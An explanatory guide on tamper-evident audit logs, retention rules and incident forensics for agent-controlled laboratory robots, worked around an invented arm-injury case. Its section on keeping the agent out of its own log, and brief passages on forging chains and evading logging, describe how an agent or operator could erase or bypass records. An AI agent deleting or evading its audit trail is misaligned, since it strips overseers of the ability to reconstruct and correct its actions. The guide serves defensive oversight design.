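To detect a rebuilt log, a reader needs something from outside it, such as an external anchor, which is a digest of the log that an outside party received at a known time. RFC 3161, an internet standard for timestamps, describes a common way to get one. The laboratory sends the digest, but not the log itself, to a timestamping authority, which returns a signed receipt containing the digest and the time.

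If the laboratory in the example gets a receipt for c94d at 14:03, the receipt shows that all four records existed by then. If someone later edits record 2 or deletes record 4, c94d will no longer appear in the log.

Sparysh and Verteletskyi distinguish three results when a reader compares a log with its anchor:

- The log ends with the anchored digest. It is complete up to that point.
- The anchored digest appears earlier in the log. The records after it have no protection yet, perhaps because the software crashed before it could anchor them.
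- The anchored digest doesn't appear. Someone has cut the log short or replaced it, or restored an older version.

An anchor protects only the records that came before it. Suppose the latest receipt covers 58e0, the digest of record 3, and someone deletes record 4 before the next receipt. The log then ends with the anchored digest and passes the check, although the record of the collision is gone. A laboratory that anchors once a day can lose up to a day of records this way. It would do better to anchor every few minutes, and immediately after an emergency stop or an unexpected contact. Frequent anchors add little data because the digest is the same size however long the log is.

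An anchor can also be made too late to reveal tampering. *The accountability gap in ROS2*, the forum discussion described earlier, gives an example from Kyvern, a tool for recording the decisions of autonomous systems. Kyvern checked that timestamp receipts matched the chain, but not how long after the records the authority had issued them. Its developer pointed out that someone with the signing key could rewrite the chain, throw away the old receipts and get new ones for the altered version.

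Sentinel Ledger, the command recorder from the same discussion, has a setting for the longest acceptable delay. With such a limit, a forger who rewrites the record of a 2 p.m. accident at 6 p.m. would also have to change the accident's recorded time to about 6 p.m., which other evidence would probably contradict. Kyvern's developer later reported adding a similar check. The project's code is now temporarily private, so outsiders can't inspect it.

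The laboratory shouldn't hold the only copies of its receipts, since it could discard the ones it doesn't like. It can send copies to an insurer or a partner institution, or publish its digests in a transparency log, a public list that accepts new entries but no changes. Readers also need to check the proof themselves. In the forum discussion, a developer of the anchoring service AnchorRegistry acknowledged that its current plug-in returned only a transaction number from the service's own interface. A reader with only that number must trust the service.

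An anchor can show that someone altered a log, but it can't restore the original. For that, a laboratory can keep a full copy in write-once storage, where nobody can change or delete it for a set time. Supported Systems' *The audit log as evidence*, the documentation for a system that manages networked loudspeakers, suggests copying the previous day's records to such storage every day and timestamping the result. The system doesn't do this by default. Daily copying also leaves the newest records unprotected for up to a day, so a robot laboratory should copy them more often.

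PALA-1 requires separate answers on whether the log is consistent, whether it is complete up to an anchor, and whether it existed at a given time. If the reader has no anchor, the completeness verdict must be "not checked" rather than "passed". Incident reports should follow the same rule.

### Keeping the agent out of its own log

An agent must not be able to write to or delete from the log of its own actions. An agent that can edit files might delete a log it considers clutter, or follow a planted instruction to remove an entry. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* therefore keeps the audit log and the list of active approvals in a store that the agent can't modify.

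The recorder can run under a separate account on the agent's computer or, better, on another machine that accepts only new records. The agent's file and command-line tools should have no access to the stored log. If the agent contributes text, such as its final report, the recorder, not the agent, should add that text to the log.

The same paper lists two attacks that this separation doesn't solve: steering the agent towards a tool that nobody logs, and flooding the harness with events. It also excludes the case of an operator who can rewrite the store. That case matters for robots because the operator may have the most to hide after an injury. External anchors are the main protection against such an operator.

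Strands Robots calls the log that an emergency stop writes "tamper-evident", but its documentation doesn't explain how a reader would detect tampering. The project overview and the pages on the mesh and security describe no hash chain, no signatures on log entries and no command for verifying the log. The term might refer to a keyed hash chain, an ordinary hash chain or only a file that the software never overwrites, and these give very different protection. The mesh page lists a source file called `audit.py`, and a laboratory should inspect the version it has installed.

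A laboratory can also test the log by copying it, changing one character in an old entry of the copy, and checking whether any supplied tool reports a problem. If none does, it is safest to treat the log as an ordinary text file.

The log is stored in the user's home directory by default, which is a concern even if it has a chain. Strands Robots warns that some downloaded control models include code that runs with the same privileges as the agent's process. Such code could probably alter the log and rebuild any chain that has no separately held key. The `STRANDS_MESH_AUDIT_DIR` setting moves the log, but this only helps if the agent's account can't alter files in the new location.

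In fleets connected through Amazon's cloud, the bridge to the cloud forwards commands, responses and emergency-stop messages by default, according to Strands Labs. If the laboratory stores those messages under a different account, it can compare them with the local log. The forwarded messages probably won't include refused commands, which the software stops before sending.

### False entries

None of these measures shows that a record was true when the software wrote it. Sparysh and Verteletskyi describe the extreme case, in which a system runs a whole session and only then writes a chain that includes whatever its owner chose. Every digest in that chain would match. Frequent anchors make this harder because the owner would have to invent the records during the session, but a prompt timestamp doesn't show that a record is true.

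A reader can find false entries only by comparing them with evidence from another source. If the log gives a speed of 0.4 metres per second but the arm's joint measurements imply 0.9, at least one of the two sources is wrong. If the log contains an approval from operator-07, the approval screen's own records should show that operator-07 was logged in at the time.

Sentinel Ledger has a second program that works out from each record which safety rule should have applied. This catches a record that names the wrong rule, but it wouldn't catch a false speed if the recorded rule fitted that speed.

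### Finding commands that nobody logged

A log with an unbroken chain can still omit most of what a robot did, because a command that was never logged leaves no gap in the chain. Recording each command before forwarding it prevents some omissions, but only for commands that pass through the recorder.

Sentinel Ledger adds a small gate next to the motors. The recorder sends each command inside its log record, and the gate lets the command through only if the record extends the chain. A command that skipped the recorder has no such record, so the gate blocks it.

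The developer acknowledges that the gate can't tell whether a record reached the disk. With this recorder, one unrecorded command can pass before the gap shows, and one command to a robot arm may be enough to injure someone. A worse recorder could let more through, which a reader would discover only afterwards. The project is still limited to its simulated conveyor and isn't yet a ROS 2 program. An AI coding assistant wrote the code, and the developer reviewed the specification and the results.

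The gate's position determines how much it can block. Kyvern's developer suggested starting with a program between the planner and the robot's base, despite the bypass problem described earlier, because it would fit into existing systems without other changes. A gate inside the base's driver, or in the ROS 2 layer that communicates with the hardware, is harder to install but much harder to bypass.

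If a laboratory can't install a gate, it can number the commands. PALA-1 gives each record a number one higher than the last, and treats a missing number as a break even if the digests match. This catches someone who removes records 40 to 45 and recalculates the digests but doesn't renumber the rest. A more careful forger would renumber them, so it helps if the robot's controller keeps its own count of the commands it receives. If the gateway sent 500 commands and the controller received 503, three came from somewhere else, and if it received 498, the network may have lost two.

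Heartbeats, the regular entries described earlier, help when no commands are being logged and entry numbers are no use. With a heartbeat every ten seconds, an unexplained gap of a minute means that the recorder failed, someone stopped it, or someone removed the entries. Heartbeats can't show that commands were reaching the recorder. To test that, the laboratory can periodically send a harmless request, such as asking the arm for its position, through the whole path and check that it appears in the log.

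Some recorders drop entries on purpose when they can't keep up. PALA-1 permits this, but the software must then log a notice of how many entries it dropped, what kind they were and over what period. In the test chain's example, the software dropped 400 entries in 12 seconds. The software must never drop such a notice or any entries from the robot's safety functions.

### Crashes and power cuts

When a program saves a record, the operating system often holds it in memory before writing it to the disk. If the power fails before the write, the record is lost even though the save appeared to succeed. Kyvern forces each record onto the disk before it returns a decision to the software that requested one. If the write fails, that software gets an error instead of a decision. However, commands don't pass through Kyvern on their way to the motors, so it can't stop a program that ignores the error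 and moves the robot.

A power cut can also leave half a record at the end of the file. PALA-1 has the checking program report this as a cut-off end, not as a break in the chain, so that a reader doesn't mistake an ordinary crash for tampering. PALA-1 also uses separate records for the start and end of a task, so a crash in the middle leaves a start record without an end record. The first new record after the restart contains the digest of the last one before the crash.

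Quaill, the checking program that labels who was in control of a robot, has the most informative tests of such failures among the forum projects. In its simulated test, a small program next to the robot built a hash chain from the messages it received, while the standard recorder saved them separately. In a run without faults, each of the chain's 1,694 links matched a recorded message, so the recorder had stored exactly the bytes that went into the chain. All seven anchored digests from the chain had valid RFC 3161 receipts from a public timestamping service.

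Quaill's developer then caused failures:

- After a simulated power cut, the new session began with a note naming the last link of the old one, and the recording passed the check.
- When the developer stopped the recorder early, it hadn't yet written its first block of data. The file was empty, and Quaill reported it as unreadable.
- When the developer stopped and restarted the program that built the chain, Quaill correctly found two chains. It also wrongly reported that someone had inserted messages during the gap.

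The developer has since fixed that last error, which was serious because an investigator who trusted the report might have accused someone of tampering. Each of the five rounds of tests exposed a bug that testing on the developer's own computer had missed. Quaill also correctly reported that it couldn't assess the integrity of an ordinary recording made without its additions. Most robot recordings today would probably get the same result.

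These results show that the method works with real recording software, but not how it performs on a physical robot with a busy network and a failing disk.

### Should a robot stop when its log fails?

Designers disagree about what a system should do when it can't write to its log. Microsoft's *Audit* describes a software agent that must not act if it can't record the action. The agent has to log sensitive operations, such as sending a Teams message to another organisation, before carrying them out. Each part of the program that performs an action has to enforce this rule because the logging module doesn't, so a new function without the check could act unrecorded. A robot system should instead put the check in one gateway that every command passes through.

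Sparysh and Verteletskyi take the opposite position, that logging must never delay the system it records. They accept that their format therefore can't guarantee that a record exists before the action it describes; it can only make a missing record visible.

There are good reasons for a robot to stop when it can't write to its log. If it keeps working, commands go unrecorded whenever the disk is full, and a misled agent might be able to fill the disk. An accident is also more likely to go unexplained, since the fault that stopped the log may have affected the robot too.

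Stopping a robot when logging fails can also be dangerous. An arm that freezes while holding a plate over a heater may start a fire, and a drone that shuts off its motors in the air will fall. If every logging fault stops the whole fleet, anyone who can fill a log's disk can shut the fleet down.

The worst case is an emergency stop that waits for the log. If a stalled disk takes one second to respond, a mobile robot moving at 2 metres per second covers another 2 metres before it receives the command. A gate like Sentinel Ledger's could block the stop altogether, because a failed recorder can't supply the record that the gate requires. The forum description doesn't mention an exception for stop commands, so anyone who adapts the design should add one. An emergency stop that cuts the power through its own circuit avoids the problem.

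The rule suggested earlier, to refuse new movements but never delay an emergency stop, mostly reconciles the two positions. A robot at rest is usually safe, and its work can wait. For a movement already under way, the laboratory should decide in advance whether the robot finishes it, stops gradually or goes to a safe position. A few protective movements, such as retracting from a heater, can be allowed without a log. The controller can keep the time of an emergency stop in memory until the log works again, and the robot should not restart before then.

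A laboratory should test these rules before relying on them. An engineer can run three separate tests while the robot is moving and nobody is near it: fill the log's disk, disconnect the network, and shut down the recorder. The engineer can press the emergency stop during each test.

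## How long should the log be kept?

A laboratory should keep its command records for several years and its ordinary video for about a week. The closest EU laws set retention periods of six months to five years for a narrower range of records, but none of those rules applied yet in early December 2026, so most operators will have to choose a period themselves.

### What happens if nobody chooses

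Strands Robots leaves the safety log to its operators and gives no retention period. If the operator doesn't set one either, the log lasts until the disk fills up, a clean-up program removes old files, or someone replaces the laptop.

The company that runs the model may also hold part of the evidence, because it receives the text and images the agent works from and returns the tool calls. It deletes its copy on its own schedule. Darinor's developer guide *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026) says that OpenAI by default keeps this data for 30 days when customers call its models from their own programs, and doesn't keep it for customers with "zero data retention" terms. Contracts differ and change, so a laboratory should check its own contract.

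In the invented incident, the arm struck the technician on 12 November. Under a 30-day default, the provider would delete its copy around 12 December. If a doctor found nerve damage in January, nobody could find out from the provider which images and instructions the agent had received.

Darinor recommends saving the agent's input in the harness just before each model call, because that is the only time all of it is in one place. If space is short, the guide suggests keeping a digest of every input and full copies of the parts that are hardest to reconstruct, mainly retrieved documents and the agent's stored memories.

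### The EU Machinery Regulation

The most relevant law for robots is the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023). It replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027 and applies to machines that go on sale or into use from that date. Its third annex contains two rules about logs.

One rule requires a machine to be able to log each new version of its safety software that someone uploads after the machine is sold, along with data about interventions, for five years after the upload. Elsewhere the annex requires machines to collect evidence of interventions in their software and of changes to its configuration, so "intervention" probably means someone changing the safety software, not an agent moving a plate.

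The other rule covers machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can work with some autonomy. These machines must record data about the decisions their safety software makes, such as slowing the arm when a camera system detects a person nearby. The data must stay available for one year after collection.

It isn't clear whether an agent makes a robot "self-evolving", a term missing from the regulation's list of definitions. A language model with fixed weights doesn't learn while in use, but an agent that writes notes and acts on them weeks later does change its behaviour, so a manufacturer could reasonably answer either way. Even if the rule applies, it covers only some of the audit log. In the invented incident, rejecting the 1.2-metres-per-second command would probably count as a safety decision, but the agent's choice of which plate to move first would not.

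Under both rules, the logs exist "exclusively" to show a national authority, after a reasoned request, that the machine conforms to the annex. These provisions give an injured technician or an insurer no right to the logs, and an operator shouldn't assume that it may use them for its own investigation. It's safer to keep a separate audit log with its own stated purpose.

The five-year period starts with each upload, so it can end while the software is still in use. If a manufacturer uploads version 7 of the safety software in March 2027 and the robot still runs it in April 2032, the required period has ended, even though the upload record would be important if an accident happened that month. A laboratory should keep version records for as long as the version is in use, and then for the normal retention period.

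These duties fall mainly on manufacturers, since the annex covers how machines are designed and built. It doesn't specify who looks after the log once the robot is in a customer's building, so the purchase contract should specify this.

A laboratory can also count as a manufacturer under European Union law, which includes anyone who builds a machine for their own use. The law treats several machines that work together under common control as one machine, so a laboratory that joins a robot arm, a plate reader and a conveyor into one automated cell may have to meet the logging rules itself. Machinery "specially designed and constructed for research purposes for temporary use in laboratories" is exempt. A rig built for a three-month experiment could qualify, but an ordinary industrial arm that stays on the bench for years probably wouldn't.

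The Next Web suggests that the regulation could also apply to whoever writes a Model Hardware Standard file, because a file that limits a robot arm's speed and angles performs a safety function. If so, each new version of the file might need an entry in the five-year log.

Manufacturers must keep the code longer than the logs. *Why the Regulation Matters*, a guide by the automation equipment maker Festo, says that they must keep the source code or programming logic of safety software for at least ten years so that authorities can examine it. An investigator may therefore still find the code behind a decision after the record of that decision is gone.

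### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The EU's AI Act has a general rule on logs, set out on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, but it applies only to high-risk AI systems as defined by the Act. These systems must be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks, follow the system's performance after sale and monitor its operation. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, the article lists what the log must contain, including the dates and times of use. The article has no such list for robots, so a log could comply with it and still omit the speed specified in a command.

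Two other articles set the retention period. Both appear in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act with the latest changes marked. Article 19 applies to providers, who develop a system or have it developed under their name, and Article 26 to deployers, who use it in their work. Both must keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. If an agent's tool calls are logged on a laboratory's server and its prompts on the provider's, the laboratory and the provider would each keep their own part.

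Six months is a minimum, and a longer period may be "appropriate" for a robot whose faults usually take a year to appear. The Act also requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the Act's dates in July 2026. The rules for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems on the market by the relevant date are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers the whole model line, so a company can keep selling new units of an unchanged design.

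The same amendments moved machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I, so most of the AI Act, including Articles 12, 19 and 26, doesn't apply to it directly. Many summaries miss this. FEDIL's *AI Act update*, from a Luxembourg business federation, lists machinery among the products affected by the August 2028 deadline. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives that date for all products "covered by Annex I" and doesn't mention the change.

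Instead, the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The requirements must reflect a list of AI Act provisions that includes Articles 12 and 19 but not Article 26. A robot's manufacturer will therefore probably face something like the six-month minimum, while a company that only uses the robot may not. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an analysis by EUROGIP, a French organisation that studies occupational risks, points out that the details depend on what the Commission adopts.

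Not every AI system in a robot counts as high-risk. Under the amended definition, a safety component is one intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure endangers them. The European Union explains that software meant solely for automation or convenience doesn't perform a safety function. An agent that moves plates seems to fit that description, but it might still count as a safety component if its mistakes could injure someone. The layer that limits the agent's speed has a safety purpose, but it may not be an AI system if it consists of fixed rules.

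| Records | Who has to act | Minimum period | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of a machine's safety software, and interventions | Manufacturer | 5 years after each upload | 20 January 2027 |
| Safety decisions of "self-evolving" machines | Manufacturer | 1 year after collection | 20 January 2027 |
| Logs of high-risk AI in listed uses, such as critical infrastructure | Provider and deployer | 6 months | 2 December 2027 |
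| Logs of high-risk AI in products such as medical devices | Provider and deployer | 6 months | 2 August 2028 |
| Logs of high-risk AI in machinery | Probably the manufacturer | To be set by the Commission, probably close to 6 months | By 2 August 2028 |

### How cars and regulated laboratories do it

Automated driving has had rules about logs for longer. The UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), in force since January 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane and control its speed for long periods. The original version allowed these systems only at speeds up to 60 kilometres per hour, and only on roads that have a physical barrier between directions of traffic and are closed to pedestrians and cyclists.

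These cars carry a data storage system that writes a short entry when the automated system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. When the storage is full, new entries replace the oldest. According to a note in the regulation, 2,500 entries correspond to about six months of use, or roughly 14 entries a day. A robot that produced 2,000 records a day would fill the same storage in 30 hours, so a laboratory can't simply copy the design.

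The regulation leaves data availability to national law. In Britain, the Vehicle Certification Agency asks manufacturers, in *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, to state how long the system retains data and how to download it. Work on the next generation of rules was still under way in May 2025, when Chen and Hynd (2025) advised the British government, in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, on which data automated vehicles should store for safety monitoring and incident investigation.

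German law on automated cars is a useful model for robot logs. Under section 63a of the Road Traffic Act, a car with an automated driving function stores the time and position whenever control passes between the driver and the system. The data must be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident. This protects drivers' privacy in ordinary use while preserving evidence when someone is likely to need it.

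Part 11 of the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) regulations requires laboratories that produce data for the agency to keep a time-stamped audit trail of when operators create, change or delete electronic records. They must keep the trail for at least as long as the records it describes. For non-clinical safety studies, such as animal tests of a new drug, that generally means at least two years after the FDA approves the product or five years after it receives the results, depending on the case.

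There is good reason to base a command's retention period on the work it supported, at least in laboratories that do regulated studies. A command to lift a robot's arm may not create any record that the FDA would want, but a command that starts a plate reader does. If the reading goes into a drug application, the laboratory should keep the command with it.

### Reasons to keep records longer

People may not connect an injury with a robot until long after the event, particularly if the injury is hearing loss or comes from repeated strain or a spilled chemical. The law allows for some of this delay. In England, an injured person usually has three years to sue from the injury or from the day they learned of it, whichever is later. In the EU, people can bring a product-liability claim ten years or more after the product went on sale.

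Regulators also have time limits. The EU's AI Office, which supervises some AI systems under the AI Act, generally has five years after an infringement to impose a fine. A company that deleted its logs after six months could struggle to defend itself.

Some faults develop so slowly that a short log doesn't cover their start. Suppose an arm's calibration drifts by 0.2 millimetres a month, and plates start to jam when the error reaches 2 millimetres, after ten months. With six months of records, an investigator would see the error grow from 0.8 to 2 millimetres but couldn't tell when it started. A complete log might show that the drift began the day after someone changed the gripper.

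Old records also help people recognise unusual behaviour. If an agent's commands break the speed limit 20 times in a week, an engineer can check last year's records to see whether that is normal. The records might show that it used to happen twice a week and became more frequent after a change of model.

Agents' long-term memory is another reason to keep logs longer. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends keeping the history of a session for as long as any memory that came from it. For example, an agent might note in March that "the reader's door is always open" after a session in which an engineer had propped it open for repairs. If the agent drives a plate into the closed door in December, the note explains the mistake, but investigators need the March session to find out why the agent wrote it. The same applies to an approval that allows repeated runs, or to an agent-written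 script that still controls a device.

### Reasons to delete them sooner

An audit log is partly a record of people at work. The entries show when operator-07 was on duty, how quickly they answered each prompt and how often they said no, and video shows much more. Data-protection law can require deleting such data once the original purpose no longer justifies keeping it, and that law takes precedence over the AI Act's six-month rule.

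A large archive also gives an intruder more to steal and takes longer to search. Storage costs vary so much between kinds of data that a single retention period for all of them makes little sense.

### How much space the records take

The space needed for command records is

S = N × r × b × d

where N is the number of robots, r is the number of records per robot per day, b is the size of a record in bytes, and d is the number of days. With 100 robots, 2,000 records a day and 512 bytes per record, the total is 102.4 million bytes a day, or about 102 megabytes. That comes to 37 gigabytes a year and 187 gigabytes in five years, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

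In the invented incident, the approved movement produced six records. At that rate, 2,000 records cover about 330 movements, or one movement every minute and a half in an eight-hour day. Records with long explanations and digital signatures may be larger than 512 bytes, but even at 4,096 bytes each, the 100 robots would produce only about 300 gigabytes a year.

Video is far larger. A camera that records at 5 megabits per second produces

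5,000,000 × 86,400 / 8 = 54 billion bytes a day

or 54 gigabytes. One camera therefore fills more space in a day than the command records of all 100 robots do in a year. If each robot had a camera, the fleet would produce 5.4 terabytes of video a day and almost 2,000 terabytes a year.

Joint measurements and the text an agent receives before each command fall in between. A six-joint arm that stores three 8-byte measurements per joint, 500 times a second, produces 6.2 gigabytes a day. The agent's text could easily reach 400 kilobytes per command. Saving all of it for 330 movements a day on each of 100 robots would take about 13 gigabytes a day. Much of that text repeats from one call to the next, so storing the repeated parts only once could reduce the total considerably.

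### A proposed schedule

The following schedule is a proposal, not a published standard, and nobody appears to have tested it on a fleet of agent-controlled robots. The last column assumes 100 robots that work around the clock, with one camera each.

| Data | How long to keep it | Approximate space |
|---|---|---|
| Commands, decisions, outcomes and changes to the rules | 5 years | 0.2 TB |
| Safety policies, software versions, scripts and calibration files | While in use, then 5 years | Small |
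| Repeat approvals, and sessions behind the agent's memories | While in use, then 5 years | Depends on the agent |
| Other model inputs and reasoning | 6 months | 2.4 TB |
| Full joint measurements | 30 days | 19 TB |
| Ordinary video | 7 days | 38 TB |
| Video saved around refused commands | 1 year | 8 TB |
| Video saved around stops and collisions | 5 years | 2 TB |

Keeping command records for five years matches the longest logging period in the Machinery Regulation and is two years longer than a three-year limit for injury claims. A manufacturer may prefer ten years because of product-liability claims, and ten years of command records would still take up less than 0.4 terabytes. A laboratory that does regulated studies should keep the relevant records for at least as long as the study data.

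The whole schedule needs about 70 terabytes. Keeping all the video for five years would need almost 10,000.

### Saving the right video

The system has to record continuously to save the minutes before an accident. The cameras can write to rolling storage, in which new video replaces the oldest. When a trigger occurs, the software copies the video from two minutes before the trigger to one minute after it, together with the joint measurements, into longer-term storage. Each three-minute clip takes about 113 megabytes at 5 megabits per second. The table's storage figures are based on 200 saved clips a day across the fleet, ten of which involve a stop or a collision.

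In the invented incident, the controller reported unexpected contact at 14:02:32. The saved clip would run from 14:00:32 to 14:03:32, which includes all the time between the old camera image on the operator's screen, taken at 14:01:52, and the contact. Investigators could then see when the technician walked up to the arm, which they couldn't learn from the log alone.

The software should save a video clip when a command is refused, even though the robot didn't move, because the clip shows what was around the robot when the agent made the request. If an agent repeats a forbidden request forty times in two minutes, the software should save one continuous clip instead of forty overlapping ones. It should also limit the total space for clips of refusals, so that a faulty agent can't use up the storage needed for video of a collision.

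Other useful triggers are a command that the safety layer altered, a difference between the commanded and measured position, and a loss of contact with the robot. Operators should also have a button that saves the last few minutes of the log, because people notice near misses that no sensor detects.

Triggers can't catch every mistake. A misplaced plate causes no alarm, and the laboratory may notice it only when the results arrive. A laboratory whose results take three weeks should keep its video for longer than that if it can. Alternatively, it could save one still image at the end of every movement. At 200 kilobytes each, the images for the whole fleet would take up about 2.4 terabytes a year, a small fraction of the space needed for video.

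A small laboratory can use simpler retention rules. One robot with 2,000 records a day produces less than 0.4 gigabytes of command records a year, so only the video and joint measurements need careful limits. The laboratory still needs a date for deleting the command records, to protect the people named in them.

### Deleting records without breaking the log

Routine deletion can look like tampering, since both leave records missing. The two are easiest to tell apart if the software deletes the oldest part of the log as a block. In the four-record chain shown earlier, suppose the software deletes records 1 and 2 when they expire. Record 3 still contains the digest of record 2, b27c. If the laboratory has kept a timestamp receipt for b27c, a reader can confirm that the remaining log starts at a point in the original chain.

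The software should also add an entry that gives the range of deleted records, the date of the deletion and the rule that required it. Without this entry, an investigator can't tell a scheduled deletion from one made to hide evidence.

Deleting a single record from the middle of the log, for example for privacy reasons, is harder. PALA-1 chains the records' headers, so the laboratory can delete a record's content and keep its header. The chain stays intact, and the header shows that a record existed. If the chain covers the content directly, deleting the content leaves a permanent break that the laboratory will have to explain.

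Timestamp receipts, the public keys for checking signatures and the description of the log format should be kept as long as the records that depend on them. Darinor recommends including the format, harness and model versions in every record, because people may be unable to interpret an old log without them.

Someone has to be able to suspend automatic deletion through a legal hold within hours of an incident, before the seven-day retention period for video ends. Backups and copies in write-once storage need the same retention schedule as the originals. Write-once storage needs particular care during setup, because a laboratory that locks its video for five years by mistake can't delete it early, regardless of how much space it takes or who appears in it.

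## What should be done with the log after an incident?

After an incident, a laboratory should immediately make people safe, stop automatic deletion, and save the contents of the robot's memory before anyone restarts it, because a restart erases some evidence. It can then copy the logs, request the model provider's records, and work out what happened.

| Step | What a delay can cost |
|---|---|
| 1. Make people safe | Further injury |
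| 2. Stop automatic deletion | Video after a few days, and the contents of a small recorder after a few hours |
| 3. Save the robot's memory | Everything in it, at the next restart or power cut |
| 4. Note how far each clock is off | The original error, once a clock corrects itself or restarts |
| 5. Copy the logs and calculate digests | Proof that nobody changed the files after the incident |
| 6. Request the model provider's records | The provider's copy, often after 30 days |
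| 7. Record who handles each copy, starting with the first | An account of the copies that doesn't depend on memory |

### Making people safe and stopping deletion

The operator should press the emergency stop and free anyone who is trapped, even if this moves the robot and disturbs the evidence. Anyone who is not busy helping can photograph the scene. It helps if the emergency stop cuts power to the motors but leaves the robot's computer running.

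Someone should also pause the agent and withdraw its access to the robot. If the agent keeps running, it may repeat the failed command or rewrite the notes it keeps between sessions, and investigators will want those notes as they were at the time of the incident.

The next step is a legal hold. Whoever is on duty needs the authority to start one without waiting for a manager or a lawyer. They also need a list of what it covers: the command log, video, joint measurements, the approval screen's records, the agent's notes, backups and staff messages about the incident. In the invented incident of 12 November, the ordinary video of the accident would be deleted on 19 November without a hold. A court may also penalise an organisation that fails to preserve evidence.

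Some recorders overwrite their records too quickly for a written order to preserve them. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) proposes a draft standard for a robot's equivalent of a flight recorder, which stores a fixed number of records and then overwrites the oldest. If such a recorder holds 10,000 records and writes one a second, it covers less than three hours. If the robot were left switched on after an accident, new records would replace the evidence even while the robot was still, so someone should immediately copy the recorder's contents or stop it from writing.

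### Saving the robot's memory

A computer's working memory holds the running programs, their network connections and often the commands people have typed, so it can contain evidence that no log has. *Volatile memory forensics for the Robot Operating System* (Mayoral Vilches, Alzola Kirschgens and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this on a simulated robot running the first version of ROS.

In that version, programs find each other through a central directory called the master, which accepts changes from anyone on the robot's internal network without a password. The researchers used an attack tool to remove one program from the directory. The program kept running, so a list of active programs looked normal, but the master had notified the robot's other programs that the removed one was no longer available.

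The researchers captured the robot's memory before and after the attack with LiME, a tool that copies memory from inside the Linux operating system. They wrote an add-on for Volatility, a program for analysing such copies. The add-on looked for a program that was still listening for network connections on a port where the other side had closed a connection. It correctly marked the attacked program as unregistered. A standard Volatility tool also recovered the history of typed commands, including the attack command and its time, 18:09:46.

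The recovered history also contained the researchers' command to start LiME, four seconds after the attack. Capturing memory changes it slightly, so investigators should write down everything they type. It's best to install the capture tool before any incident, because installing it afterwards can overwrite part of the memory it is meant to save. Investigators should save the copy to an external drive to avoid writing to the robot's disk.

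Mayoral Vilches and colleagues warn that they validated their detection rule only in a simple scenario, with two small programs exchanging messages. ROS 2 has no master, so this attack doesn't work on it, but the method of capturing memory does. They also say that an earlier study, *A forensic investigation of robot operating system*, didn't give enough detail for others to reproduce the work. That study described its method as the first for acquiring and analysing the memory of ROS devices.

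A small laboratory may reasonably skip copying the controller's memory after a minor collision. The copy matters most when someone suspects an intruder, or when the robot moved without a logged command. Many commercial arms don't let their owners make this copy, so the laboratory should ask the manufacturer in advance what a restart erases.

### Clocks, copies and outside records

Before restarting anything, someone should photograph each device's clock next to a reference clock, such as a phone that sets its time from the network. Many devices correct their clocks when they restart, which removes the evidence of how wrong they were. In the draft standard for the ethical black box, each record includes the robot's time as well as the recorder's, in case the two differ.

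The laboratory can then copy the files to two separate drives, calculate a digest of every file, and send the digests to someone outside the laboratory, such as its insurer. Investigators should work only on a third copy.

The copy should include whatever a reader needs to interpret the log: the safety policy, calibration files, scripts, software versions and any table that explains the log's identifiers. For robots that run ROS, it should also include the rosbag files, which *Forensic Investigation in Robots* (Janarthanan and Zargari, 2024) calls crucial for preserving data.

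The request to the model provider should ask it to preserve the records immediately and hand them over later, since the handover may take weeks of legal discussion. The request should give the account, the time range in UTC and, if the log has them, the identifiers of the model calls. Under the zero-retention terms described earlier, the provider may have no records. Cloud services and the robot's manufacturer may also hold records.

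Every copy should have a custody record, which can be a paper form, listing who made the copy, when and from which device, its digest, where it is stored and who has opened it since. If a video file later turns out to be missing two minutes, investigators can use the record to see who could have removed them and whether the gap was there from the start.

### Building a timeline

The ten log records of the invented arm incident show when the requests, the approval and the contact occurred, but not when the technician arrived. Suppose the laboratory also saved a video clip, the arm's joint measurements and everything the model received.

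The video recorder's clock is nine seconds slow. The arm stops at 14:02:23 by the recorder's clock and at 14:02:32 by the gateway's, and a photograph taken an hour after the accident shows the same difference. Investigators therefore add nine seconds to every time in the video. They don't correct the time of the still image on the operator's screen, because it came from the gateway's clock.

| Gateway time | Event | Evidence |
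|---|---|---|
| 14:01:52.0 | Camera takes the still image later shown to the operator; the bench is clear | Record 6 and the saved image |
| 14:02:10.1 | Agent requests 1.2 m/s; gateway rejects it | Records 2 and 3 |
| 14:02:14.3 | Agent requests 0.9 m/s | Record 4 |
| 14:02:15.0 | Approval prompt appears | Record 6 |
| 14:02:20 | Technician walks up and reaches across the bench | Video, plus 9 seconds |
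| 14:02:31.2 | Operator answers "y" | Record 7 |
| 14:02:31.5 | Gateway sends the command | Record 8 |
| 14:02:32.1 | Arm stops after unexpected contact | Record 9, joint measurements and video |
| 14:09:40 | Operator reports the injury | Record 10 |

The technician had been at the bench for 11 seconds when the operator approved the movement.

The clock correction changes the remedy. The technician arrived five seconds after the prompt appeared, so a fresh photograph taken for the prompt would have shown a clear bench too. The operator needed live video, or the gateway needed to check for people just before sending the command. Without the correction, the technician seems to arrive at 14:02:11, four seconds before the prompt, and the laboratory might instead decide to take a fresh photograph for every prompt.

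Investigators can also check whether the numbers in the log agree with one another. The arm moved from x 0.10, y −0.40 to x 0.39, y −0.06, with no change in height, so the distance was

√(0.29² + 0.34²) ≈ 0.45 metres

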